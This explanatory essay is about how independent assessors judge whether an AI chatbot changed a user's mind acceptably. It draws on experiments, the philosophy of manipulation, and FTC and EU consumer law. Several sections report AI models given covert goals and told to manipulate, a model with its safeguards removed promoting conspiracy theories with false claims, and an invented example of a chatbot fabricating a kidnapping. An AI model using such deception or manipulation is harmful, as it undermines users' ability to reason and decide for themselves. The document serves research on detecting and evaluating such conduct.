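# Judging someone else's change of mind: independent assessors of AI persuasion

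## What it means to judge persuasion from outside

In independent assessment of AI persuasion, people who took no part in a conversation read a written record of it, the transcript, and judge whether the AI system changed someone's mind acceptably. These readers are the assessors, and those who judge the same set of conversations make up a panel. The person who talked to the system is the participant. The method is young, and much of what researchers know about its weaknesses comes from law, psychology and work on labelling manipulative dialogue.

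In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, an early AI study with outside readers, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side, and their opinions shifted towards that side. Five hundred independent judges then evaluated the opinions in the posts, which required them to work out what each writer was saying. It is harder to judge whether the assistant influenced a writer in an acceptable way, because a reader first needs a standard for what is acceptable.

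### A shift from 35 to 60

In an invented example, a user talks to a chatbot about police use of live facial recognition, software that compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. She rates her support for it at 35 on a scale from 0 to 100 before the conversation and at 60 afterwards.

Her answer could have changed because she changed a belief, meaning her view of how the world is. Perhaps she used to think the software often picked out the wrong person and now thinks it seldom does. Or she may have changed a preference, meaning her view of how the world should be. She might see the facts as she did before but now care less about walking through town unidentified. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. They define a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or not, "that brings about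 a sense of liking or disliking for something".

In practice, changes in belief and changes in values are hard to separate. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out, when people change their minds about what is true, they also change their minds about what is useful to them, so a rise in support may reflect only a new belief. A change in what someone values for its own sake is harder to judge, and it need not leave her any better informed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of a person deciding whether to back a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland. Or it might leave his beliefs about the forest unchanged and pressure him, without his noticing, into ranking economic need above the environment. An assessor can check whether the forest is degraded scrubland,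 but has no comparable way to check the new ranking.

The size of the shift doesn't help with any of this, because very different conversations could leave the user at 60. In one version of the invented case, the chatbot might give accurate error rates and answer the user's objections. In another, it might make up a local kidnapping that the cameras would have prevented and ask how she would explain her vote to the parents.

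Experiments also support this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, tested the same model under different instructions. In one condition, the model had a covert goal and was told to pursue it using manipulative cues, which are observable moves such as appealing to guilt or creating false urgency. In another, it had the same covert goal but was told not to deceive and was not told to use the cues. On public policy topics, 30.3% of responses in the first condition contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% in the second, but there was no significant difference in how often participants changed or strengthened their policy views. In the finance experiments, however, the instructions to manipulate did strengthen more people's beliefs. The second condition was also not an example of open reasoning,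 because the chatbot still hid its goal.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing shifts of equal size that differ in merit. In the first experiment, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whose safeguards developers had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, and the difference in size was not significant. An automated fact-check rated 26.5% of the model's checkable claims as false when it was promoting a theory and 11.8% when it was debunking one, so a conversation can push someone towards the truth with bad evidence. Shifts of 40 points or more were more common among people whose theory the model had attacked (16%) than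 among those whose theory it had promoted (7%). An assessor who treated large shifts as a warning sign would therefore have flagged debunking conversations more often than those promoting a conspiracy theory.

### Why not leave it to the participant

A participant has a good claim to judge her own change of mind, since she was in the conversation and knows her own thoughts, but someone whom a chatbot has misled may not know it. In the conspiracy experiment, people whom the model had argued towards a theory rated its arguments as stronger than the other group did (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), and the two groups thought their chatbots about equally unbiased. The researchers then told the misled group what had happened, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. These people seem to have lacked information, so an alternative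 to a panel might be to tell the participant everything and ask her again. But the debrief was itself a persuasive conversation with an AI, so the drop doesn't clearly show what people would conclude by themselves.

A participant may also fail to notice that her view has changed. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams had people read a one-sided text about whether spanking works as discipline and then recall what they had believed beforehand. Their recollections leaned towards what they believed after reading it. The user in the invented case might sincerely report that she had always been fairly relaxed about facial recognition, and only the 35 on file would show otherwise. Distrust of AI doesn't offer much protection. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries shown alongside user reviews, participants were sceptical of the summaries but were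 often influenced even by those they had marked as unhelpful.

A person's fluent defence of a new view is poor evidence of how they came to hold it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements, then used a concealed paper slip to reverse the wording of two of them. One statement concerned government surveillance of e-mail and internet traffic, so a person who had wanted it forbidden might find that her handwritten answer now favoured permitting it. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. Participants did catch nearly half of the individual reversals. The study supports only this fairly narrow conclusion, and applying it to chatbots takes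 an inference because nobody had tried to persuade the participants of anything.

User approval has the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues looked at feedback from users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, most of the users who had visibly adopted distorted beliefs kept them and expressed no regret. These findings depend on the outside judgment being correct, since an AI model decided which conversations to flag.

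### What an outsider gains and lacks

An assessor has some distance because she did not spend twenty minutes being agreeable to the chatbot and has no earlier opinion of her own to defend. She can also compare conversations. If she reads many of the ones about facial recognition, she may notice that six of them describe the same kidnapping, each time in the participant's own town, which no single participant could have spotted.

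An assessor may also know what the operator told the system to do. In the experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to a manipulative AI agent with a hidden incentive, rated its advice for accuracy and bias, and wrote down what they thought it had been trying to achieve. The researchers revealed the incentive only afterwards. An assessor who had read the agent's instructions would know from the start what participants learned at the debrief.

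However, the assessor does not know the participant. Sharma and colleagues mostly rated only the *potential* for harm, because a person's authentic values seldom appear in a transcript. They compare this to a doctor, who has power over a patient because he controls her prescriptions and much of what she understands about her own health. Whether he misuses that power depends on what she considers good for her. In the facial recognition case, an appeal to the safety of children might manipulate one participant but be a fair reminder to another who has worried about it for years. A statistic that looks decisive on the page may have been already familiar to the participant, who was moved by something the assessor skimmed. A transcript also preserves little of what the exchange was like, such as whether the fifth repetition of a point felt like patience or nagging.

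There is a limited case for asking outsiders to judge persuasion. They are better placed to judge what the chatbot did than what that meant to the person talking to it.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" broadly to mean any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. In rational persuasion, the benign kind, the persuader offers facts and reasons, is open about the goal, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the other person's scrutiny.

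Manipulation works by bypassing or misusing a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists everyday examples, such as exaggerating the advantages of one option, making someone feel guilty for preferring the other, and leading her to doubt her own judgment. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation is essentially bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. Whether an act counts as manipulation can also depend on the details. For example, making someone feel guilty about what she plans to do may not be manipulation if the plan is seriously immoral.

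Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. This definition is hard to apply because an assessor who finds a false statistic in a transcript usually cannot tell whether it was deliberate or a mistake. Coercion changes a person's options rather than her reasoning. For example, a chatbot would be coercing a user if it threatened to close her account unless she changed her answer.

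In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) describes harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. The study itself counts the manipulative process as a harm even when the attempt fails. Assessors can apply the study's version more easily, because a panel can tell whether the chatbot invented a kidnapping but not whether 60 is a harmful level of support for facial recognition.

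Legitimate influence is influence that changes a mind in an acceptable way. The term has no definite meaning until a study states its standard for what is acceptable, and two studies with different standards may both be right about the same conversation. Endorsement is narrower. It is the participant's approval of the change and of how it came about, which she may give herself or someone else may predict. The definition has two parts because, as Franklin and colleagues explain, people have preferences about which preferences to have and about how they acquire them. The user might be content to support facial recognition and still resent having been persuaded by a fiction. She might also endorse both the change and how it came about because nobody has told her about the fiction, so endorsement alone does not settle whether the influence was legitimate.

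### The steps of a panel study

Suppose researchers have collected 200 conversations like the invented one, each with a different participant who rated her support before and after. Five assessors rate each conversation after reading it, which gives 1,000 ratings.

1. The researchers choose the question. "Did the chatbot manipulate this person?" and "Would she approve of how her view changed?" can get different answers from the same assessor.
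2. They write down the standard, with examples of what counts. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which covers conversations between two AI assistants, has usefully fussy rules of this kind. Ordinary courtesy is not persuasion. Urgency about a deadline is not a threat unless a refusal would bring some bad consequence on the other assistant or a third party.
3. They recruit the assessors, who may be lay people or experts and who may well have opinions of their own about facial recognition.
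4. They decide what the assessors see: the transcript alone, or also the chatbot's instructions and the participant's two scores.
5. Each assessor rates the conversations without seeing anyone else's answers.
6. The researchers measure inter-rater agreement, which is how far assessors give the same rating to the same conversation, usually after a correction for chance.
7. They combine the five ratings of each conversation into a single panel verdict, for instance by majority.
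8. They compare the panel verdict with the participant's verdict, her own statement of whether the change was acceptable.

Researchers do best to choose the rule in step 7 before they look at any ratings, because otherwise they could pick the rule that gives the result they want. For example, if three of five assessors object to a conversation, it fails under a majority rule but passes under a rule that fails a conversation only when all five object.

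At step 5, a large language model may replace the assessors, usually after researchers check its ratings against human ones. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers on 499 chatbot turns, as well as annotations from experts and their own team, and used them to test how well a model identified manipulative cues. They then used the model to count those cues in every conversation in the public policy experiments.

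## Choosing the question that assessors answer

In a fuller version of the invented conversation, the user starts at 35 and says that false matches are her main objection to facial recognition. She also mentions that she never trusts advice from anyone who profits if she takes it. The chatbot gives accurate error rates and explains how officers check a match before they stop someone. It then describes a real case in which the cameras found a missing boy, and asks how she would explain to his parents a vote against the cameras. She finishes at 60. The company that runs the chatbot also sells the cameras. The chatbot never mentions this, but the assessors know it from the chatbot's instructions.

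Researchers could ask an assessor any of four questions about this transcript, and one careful assessor could give four different answers.

1. Which manipulative cues does the text contain? There is one, the appeal to guilt in the remark about the boy's parents.
2. Was the influence acceptable? On balance, yes. The facts were true and met her main objection, and the appeal to guilt was brief and concerned a real family.
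3. Would this participant endorse the change if she were fully informed? Probably not. Once she learned who sells the cameras, she would be likely to throw out everything the chatbot had told her.
4. Ought she to endorse it? In part. The error rates are correct whoever supplies them, so she has good reason to keep her new view, but she also has good reason to object to the concealment.

When the only item on a rating form is "Was this manipulative?", each assessor has to decide which of these questions to answer, so two assessors may read the conversation the same way and still give different ratings.

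The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates identifying manipulation from evaluating it, which is roughly the difference between asking assessors about cues and asking them about acceptability. In one of its examples, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. This seems to be justified manipulation, which would be a contradiction if "manipulation" meant wrongful influence. The philosopher Allen Wood therefore prefers to use the word for facts about a situation, which can then be reasons to condemn it. In a panel study, the same separation lets researchers see whether assessors disagree about what the chatbot did or about how much it matters.

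On one common view, manipulation always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. On that view, the interrogator should still prefer a method without manipulation if one would work. The form could therefore include a follow-up question about whether the chatbot could have made the same point without the cue. In the example it could have, because the boy's case supports the cameras just as well without the question about his parents.

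### Four accounts of manipulation as rubric items

Assessors also need to know what to look for, and the philosophical accounts help because each one points to a different feature of the conversation.

Some accounts hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers things like hypnosis and subliminal messages but excludes almost every everyday tactic, including guilt trips and exaggeration. A looser version, which counts any non-rational influence, is too broad, because it would include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body and perhaps even dressing well for an interview. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a more workable version, which defines manipulation as hidden influence. As a rubric item, this becomes: "Did the chatbot influence her in a way that she did not notice and could not easily have noticed?"

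The philosopher Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that influence can be manipulative without being hidden. In a case he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. She knows what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. On that account, a salesman who appeals to a car buyer's pride has not manipulated him if the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman would have done the same to a more gullible customer. If two participants received identical messages and only one noticed the influence, assessors using this account would have to pass one conversation and fail the other. A transcript seldom shows what a participant noticed.

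On the trickery account, which Robert Noggle set out in 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A false belief falls short, as does an emotion that does not fit the situation. Attention can also go wrong, when someone dwells on a detail that has little bearing on the choice. The rubric item would be "Did the chatbot try to give her a false belief or a misplaced emotion, or to fix her attention on something that hardly matters?" Philosophers disagree about whose standards apply. If they are the manipulator's own, a chatbot that passes on a false statistic from a bad source has not manipulated anyone. If the standards are objective, an assessor can check the statistic without guessing what the chatbot "believed".

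Defining manipulation as trickery does not obviously cover nagging, peer pressure or emotional blackmail. Klenk's example is a husband who tells his wife to eat the food he has cooked or he will hurt himself. Defining manipulation as pressure fits these cases better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise, although he is not convinced that he needs it. He could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. For a chatbot, the item could read: "Did the chatbot make it unpleasant or otherwise bad for her to keep her view, while still leaving her able to keep it?" The second half excludes coercion. Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation, so a "no" on this item does not rule out manipulation.

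Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to think, feel or do something and does not care whether the method helps her see any reasons for it. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk turns this into two conditions, and an influencer who violates either is manipulating. The method must reveal reasons to the other person, and the influencer must be someone who would have chosen a different method if it had not. An image or a display of emotion can reveal reasons too, so the story of the missing boy might pass if it helps the user grasp what the cameras are for. The matching rubric items are "Did this help her see a real reason?" and "Would the chatbot have dropped it if it had not?"

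These accounts differ on a case Klenk calls "hijacking reason". A politician who does not care about the environment notices that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins the election. Nobody has tricked or pressured the voters, yet Klenk counts this as manipulation because the politician would have said whatever worked. The table applies the items to this case and two others, with the chatbot in the politician's place.

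| Rubric item | Accurate arguments, used only because they work on her | An invented kidnapping, told as news | Open and repeated nagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, unless a hidden goal counts | Yes | No |
| Trickery | No | Yes | No |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes |
| Carelessness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The column of accurate arguments is the hard case, and probably a common one. If an operator tells a chatbot only to raise a user's support, nearly all of its conversations will fail the carelessness item, including those in which it says nothing false or unfair. This may be the right result for the operator, but assessors can't use the item to tell a good conversation from a bad one. This would not trouble Klenk, because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. He allows that parents often manipulate small children permissibly. A study that used his account would therefore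 need a separate item on acceptability.

The carelessness account also depends on what the influencer would have done in other circumstances, which nobody can tell from a transcript. With a chatbot, researchers could find out by removing the favourable error rates from its briefing, rerunning the conversation, and seeing whether it concedes the point or makes up better figures. One such test for each system would be more informative than hundreds of guesses by assessors.

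Several of the accounts also depend on what the manipulator intends, and it is unclear whether a chatbot intends anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests website designs and keeps those that increase purchases. It might settle on designs that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers variously respond that manipulation needs no intent, that the algorithm does not really manipulate, that it does so in a looser sense, or that the fault lies with designers who took too little care. Assessors do not have to settle this, because researchers can ask them what the chatbot's words were likely to do to the user's reasoning, without using the word "tried".

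One definition probably couldn't cover every case, either. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen both argue that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it matters more to identify the feature that prompts the accusation and ask whether that feature is a problem. This favours giving a panel several narrow items instead of a single broad one, and keeping the answers separate. An assessor could then mark the invented kidnapping as trickery and the nagging as pressure without having to say what they have in common.

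### From a taxonomy to eight cues

Much of the current work on AI goes further and lists specific tactics. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulative output as output that is likely to shape what people believe, prefer or do by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in a way that is likely to damage their decision-making. Defining manipulation by its likely effects avoids the problem of intent.

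Their taxonomy has six mechanisms of persuasion, each with a list of features that a model might show:

- trust and rapport, for example through flattery or by agreeing with whatever the user says
- anthropomorphism, such as speaking as "I" or simulating feelings
- personalisation, including adapting to a user's views or personality
- deception and lack of transparency, for instance by claiming false expertise
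- manipulative strategies, among them fearmongering, gaslighting, scapegoating and threats
- changes to how a choice is presented, such as cherry-picking or adding a decoy option

Some of these mechanisms are more suspect than others. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation itself, since good rational persuasion includes giving people reasons that bear on their own lives. They also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence about exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session.

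One reason for assessors to judge the process of persuasion is that its outcomes vary so much between people. If an AI system persuades users to count calories, one may reach a healthy weight while another, already underweight, becomes ill. Assessors who judge the process do not need to know which user they are reading about.

Akbulut and colleagues consulted independent experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, then chose eight cues from this taxonomy for their experiments. The cues are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning (blaming or disparaging an out-group), raising doubt about the user's surroundings, raising doubt about her perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

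Several of the definitions require a judgment as well as a description. An appeal to fear must exaggerate a real danger or make one up, so an assessor has to know how large the danger is. Scapegoating must lay blame "unfairly". Other definitions contain no such test. Making someone feel that she has acted wrongly counts as an appeal to guilt even if she has. Raising questions about the validity of what other people or the news media have told her can count as sowing doubt in her surroundings, so a chatbot could meet that definition by correcting a bad newspaper story. A cue of this sort gives an assessor a reason to look more closely at the conversation, but she could mark it and still find nothing to object to.

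The list also has gaps. Suppose the chatbot falsely says that the software makes one mistake in ten million scans. This deception may well move the user from 35 to 60, yet it fits none of the eight cues. An invented kidnapping does count, but only as an appeal to fear. Flattery, false expertise and cherry-picking are also in the larger taxonomy but not among the eight cues. A transcript with no cues may therefore still contain serious manipulation as the taxonomy defines it.

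### What the DeepMind experiments found

The study consisted of nine experiments on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. Two thirds of them then discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The others read one-sided information cards. Live facial recognition was one of the policy topics in both the UK and the US.

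Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint in the direction the model was arguing for, such as from 35 to 60. They counted it as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on the model's side moved at least halfway towards the end of the scale. They also tested behaviour. In the policy experiments, for example, participants could offer to sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group that the researchers had invented.

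The version of the model instructed to manipulate used cues in 30.3% of its policy replies, compared with 8.8% for the version with only a covert goal. These figures come from a language model whose validation against human ratings gave mixed results on difficult cases. The two versions had almost the same effect on policy beliefs. Of the participants who could have strengthened their view, 56% did so with the manipulative version and 55% with the other, compared with 47% of those who read the cards. In health, as in finance, the instruction to manipulate made some difference. The manipulative version flipped 55% of the health preferences it argued against, and the version with only a covert goal flipped 41%. However, the researchers did not count cues in those conversations, so it is not certain that the cues caused the difference.

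Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or raised doubt about their surroundings. No cue had a significant association with behaviour. The experiment did not assign individual cues at random, so these correlations don't show that guilt-tripping protects people from persuasion. A model might turn to fear and guilt when a participant is already resisting, and the appeals would then be associated with less belief change even if they had no effect.

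### A verdict built on counting cues

A count of cues is a poor guide to whether the chatbot changed someone's mind. Researchers should judge that from the scores they have from before and after the conversation. The count is still useful for judging the attempt itself, since a panel can condemn an attempt that fails. But the panel cannot conclude that an attempt with more cues probably changed the person's mind more.

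Turning a count into a verdict requires a threshold, and the obvious one is stricter than it looks. Suppose a conversation fails if any reply contains a cue, and suppose that each reply has the same chance of containing one, independently of the others. For the version with only a covert goal, the chance that a conversation with five replies fails is then

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of its conversations would fail, as would about 84% of the manipulative version's. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both numbers, but longer conversations would still fail more often just because of their length. Using the share of replies that contain a cue solves this problem, but a chatbot could then dilute one vicious remark with twenty polite ones.

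Counting also gives every cue the same weight. The remark about the missing boy's parents adds one to the total, and so would telling the user that she must be misremembering her own arrest. If assessors mark each cue and then say separately how serious it was and whether the facts justified it, researchers can still count the cues later, without losing the judgments of seriousness that a count leaves out.

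Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations between two AI models, with one playing the participant. When they instructed the other model simply to help with the decision, 1.9% of its replies still contained a cue. Raising doubt about outside sources was more prominent among these cues than when the model had a side to argue. A panel study would benefit from including ordinary, helpful conversations like these to measure how often a chatbot that has done nothing wrong would fail under its rules.

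### Predicting what the participant would endorse

The prediction question avoids some of these problems because it makes the participant's own values the standard. It also needs the words "fully informed". Without them, an assessor could be predicting approval that depends mostly on what the participant failed to notice. In the policy experiments, participants rated whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective. The manipulative version scored 3.50 out of 5 and the other version 3.70, a small difference given how much more often the manipulative version used cues.

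"Fully informed" should therefore mean knowing everything on a specific list. In the facial recognition case, the list might include the chatbot's instructions, who sells the cameras, corrections to any false claims, and her original score of 35. Without a list, one assessor may imagine a participant who has learned only about the company, while another imagines one who has read all the research on policing.

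When patients cannot speak for themselves, doctors often ask a relative to make a similar judgment about what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that compared such predictions with the patients' own answers about hypothetical treatments. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, and they did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment wishes with them.

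This is discouraging for a panel, since these surrogates had mostly known the patient for years, while an assessor has perhaps ten pages of chat. But the comparison is limited. Relatives may confuse what the patient wants with what they want for the patient, and an assessor has less at stake. A transcript also contains direct evidence on the topic in dispute, such as the user's remark about people who profit from their advice. And an assessor predicts how someone would feel about having been influenced, rather than which treatment they would choose, which may be easier if nearly everyone resents certain things. The medical figure is a good reason to test assessors' predictions before relying on them, but it is not an estimate of their accuracy.

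Such a test is fairly easy to design. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed every participant with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. A study with the same design could ask each participant after the debrief whether she approved of the change and of how it came about, and compare her answer with the assessors' prediction. The debrief would have to be as neutral as possible, so that it did not persuade participants a second time.

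The result would also need a baseline. If 70% of debriefed participants object, an assessor who always predicts an objection will be right 70% of the time without reading anything. A panel shows some insight into individual participants only if it beats that figure. The existing AI work does not settle whether outsiders can predict endorsement, because Akbulut and colleagues asked their annotators about cues, and Sharma and colleagues had a model rate the potential for harm.

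### Whether she ought to endorse it

Asking what the participant ought to endorse can seem to keep her ignorance and quirks from affecting the assessment. If she would reject accurate error rates only because a camera company supplied them, an assessor may feel that she is mistaken and that her objection should not count against the conversation.

"Ought" is ambiguous here. It can mean what follows from the user's own values once she has the facts and reasons well. On this reading, the assessor starts from what the user said about false matches and asks whether the error rates answer that concern. "Ought" can also mean what is right, whatever the user values. On that reading, an assessor who thinks the police should never have this technology will say that the user ought not to endorse any move towards 60, however fairly the chatbot argued. The form has to specify one of these readings, and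 only the first limits how much the assessor's own view of facial recognition affects the verdict.

Either way, it helps to ask separately about the new view and how the user reached it, because a single yes or no would hide any difference between the two judgments. Massimo Renzo, whose account is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a manipulator can lead someone to do what she has good reason to do, but for the wrong reason. If the user ends at 60 because she could not face the boy's parents, she may be right to stay there and also right to object to how she got there.

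Assessors also can't assume that a sensible person would object to every non-rational influence. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is pervasive in human life and often benign. Her best-known example is courtship, where people may even welcome it. A user can ask a chatbot to nag her into going running without being mistaken about her own interests, but an assessor who never saw that request would probably fail the conversation for pressuring her.

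## Legal standards for judging influence on another person

Judges and regulators have long done work similar to the panel's. They examine a contract, a will or an advertisement after the event and decide whether one party influenced another unacceptably, without having felt the influence themselves. Their rules are worth borrowing because they break a vague question into smaller ones that a panel can check.

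Deception law mostly concerns how a typical person would understand a message, while the law of undue influence concerns what happened between two particular people. Courts can find undue influence even if nobody said anything false.

### The American test for deception

The US Federal Trade Commission polices advertising and sales practices. In a policy statement that it sent to a congressional committee in October 1983, the FTC (1983) reduced its past cases to three elements:

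1. A seller makes a representation, leaves something out or follows a practice, and this is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

The first element requires only that the message was likely to mislead, so the Commission does not have to find anyone who was actually misled. An assessor who borrowed this element would have to judge how likely this was at the time of the conversation. That is harder once she has seen the score of 60, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was foreseeable.

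The Commission also judges an advertisement as a whole. The label on Listerine mouthwash had a claim about killing germs by the million just before a line about colds and sore throats. The Commission held that the two together implied the product would prevent or cure colds. Assessors who mark a chatbot's replies one at a time could miss this kind of effect, since two replies that are harmless separately may mislead together.

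A statement can be deceptive even if it is later corrected. The Commission treated encyclopedia sellers' misrepresentations about why they were calling on people as deceptive, even though customers learned the truth before they bought anything. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that invents a kidnapping in its second reply and withdraws the claim in its tenth may still have deceived the user.

Omissions are harder to judge. A seller may stay silent about facts that would help buyers, as long as neither his statements nor the setting of the sale leaves them with a false belief. In one case, a dealer was selling late-model used cars at close to list price. Buyers would assume from the price that the cars had not been used in a way that seriously reduced their value, so the dealer had to disclose any such use.

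The second element protects sellers from liability for odd misunderstandings. In the Commission's example, selling American-made Danish pastry under that name is not deceptive just because a few people believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most consumers do not share it. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Misleading "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough, though the statement sets no percentage for "significant".

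The older standard was more protective. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 24 Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, a "capacity to deceive" was enough before 1983, and an appeals court had said that the law protects a public that includes "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". Critics complained that the new wording would make deception harder to prove. Two commissioners, Pertschuk and Bailey, dissented from the statement.

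When a seller targets a particular audience, the Commission considers how a reasonable member of that audience would respond. If a company markets a cure to terminally ill people, the Commission considers how the marketing would affect an ordinary person in their position, who may be especially open to exaggerated hopes. The rule can also favour the seller, because the Commission judges a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know.

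On the third element, the Commission presumes that some things are material, including explicit claims, information about safety or cost, and facts the seller knew an ordinary consumer would need. It also accepts consumers' preferences without asking whether they are justified, so the facial recognition user's distrust of advice from interested parties would count even if an assessor thought it unjustified.

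The rules on opinions also fit chatbots, though not perfectly. The Commission generally does not act against opinions if consumers understand where they come from and how far they can rely on them. It can act if speakers do not honestly hold the opinion, or misrepresent its basis or their own qualifications. Nobody knows how to establish whether a chatbot honestly holds an opinion about the cameras, but an assessor can check whether it falsely claimed to have compared all the studies.

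### Surveys as evidence

The Commission can often tell what an advertisement means by reading it, particularly when the claim is explicit. For implied claims, it sometimes requires outside evidence, such as expert opinion, consumer testimony, surveys and copy tests. In a copy test, researchers show people an advertisement and ask what they took from it.

*Leonard Porter*, a case about souvenirs in Alaska, shows why this evidence can matter. The complaint alleged that buyers would wrongly think Alaskan natives had made the unmarked goods by hand. The Commission dismissed it because nobody had shown that buyers believed this, and the commissioners would not infer it from the goods alone.

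A panel study could follow the same practice. Researchers could show the start of the conversation to a few hundred people and ask who they think runs the chatbot and whether it has anything to gain. The five assessors would then receive the answer as a fact, instead of guessing what users would infer from the chatbot's silence about its owner. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) proposes simulated lay judgments as a cheaper check on judges' intuitions, but such a simulation would need checking against real people.

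US practitioners still rely on the 1983 test. An outline from the Association of National Advertisers, ANA (2025), cites it along with a federal appeals court's approval in 1992. When the FTC (2016) restated the test in a later policy statement, it made clear that its authority there covered only commercial speech. A chatbot that argues about policing might be outside the FTC's reach even if its owner sells the cameras, but a panel could still use the test.

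### The average consumer in Europe

Directive 2005/29/EC, the EU's law on unfair commercial practices, judges a practice by its effect on an "average consumer" who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Courts also take account of social, cultural and linguistic factors. Part of the test for unfairness is whether the practice materially distorts this consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to, by impairing her decision so much that she chooses something she otherwise would not have.

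Some practices are likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. Under the Directive, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, courts judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group, even if the trader did not target the group.

Critics have long argued that the law's "average consumer" is more rational than real people are. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice addressed this in a case about Compass Banca, an Italian bank. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, describe how the bank offered people a loan and, at the same signing, optional insurance against risks unrelated to the loan. Italy's competition authority argued that presenting the two together made them look inseparable, asked for a seven-day gap between the two signatures, and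 eventually fined the bank 4.7 million euros. On appeal, an Italian court asked whether the average consumer standard should reflect what psychologists know about irrational choices.

The Court kept the standard but accepted that an average consumer can have cognitive biases, which are predictable errors in judgment. It added that the mere influence of a bias does not make a practice unfair. For a practice to be unfair, it must be "duly established" that it materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour in the particular situation. IPPT's *CJEU* (2025) summarises the ruling as finding that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not always aggressive or unfair, even if it is likely to create a framing bias. Once an authority finds a trader's practice unfair, EU law does not prevent the authority from requiring a cooling-off period, subject to some conditions.

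The legal blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) points out that the Court used "framing" to mean what the bank did, although the word usually refers to the bias in the customer's mind. Rubrics for chatbots can cause the same confusion. "Appeal to guilt" can mean that the chatbot made a certain kind of statement or that the user felt guilty, and a transcript contains good evidence only of what the chatbot said.

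In a panel study, the ruling would mean that after an assessor spots a bias-exploiting tactic, someone still has to show that it makes a difference. National courts use their own judgment of how an average consumer would react, but researchers can do better by running the facial recognition conversation with and without the question about the missing boy's parents and comparing the average shifts. They can also borrow the cooling-off period by asking participants for their scores again after a week.

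Hinrichs and De Hert think that the Court set a high threshold and that courts in different countries will probably apply it differently. They also discuss scholars who want to treat vulnerability as something everyone has, rather than as a trait of special groups. This approach would suit digital markets, where a service may be able to infer a person's weaknesses or create new ones.

### Undue influence in England and California

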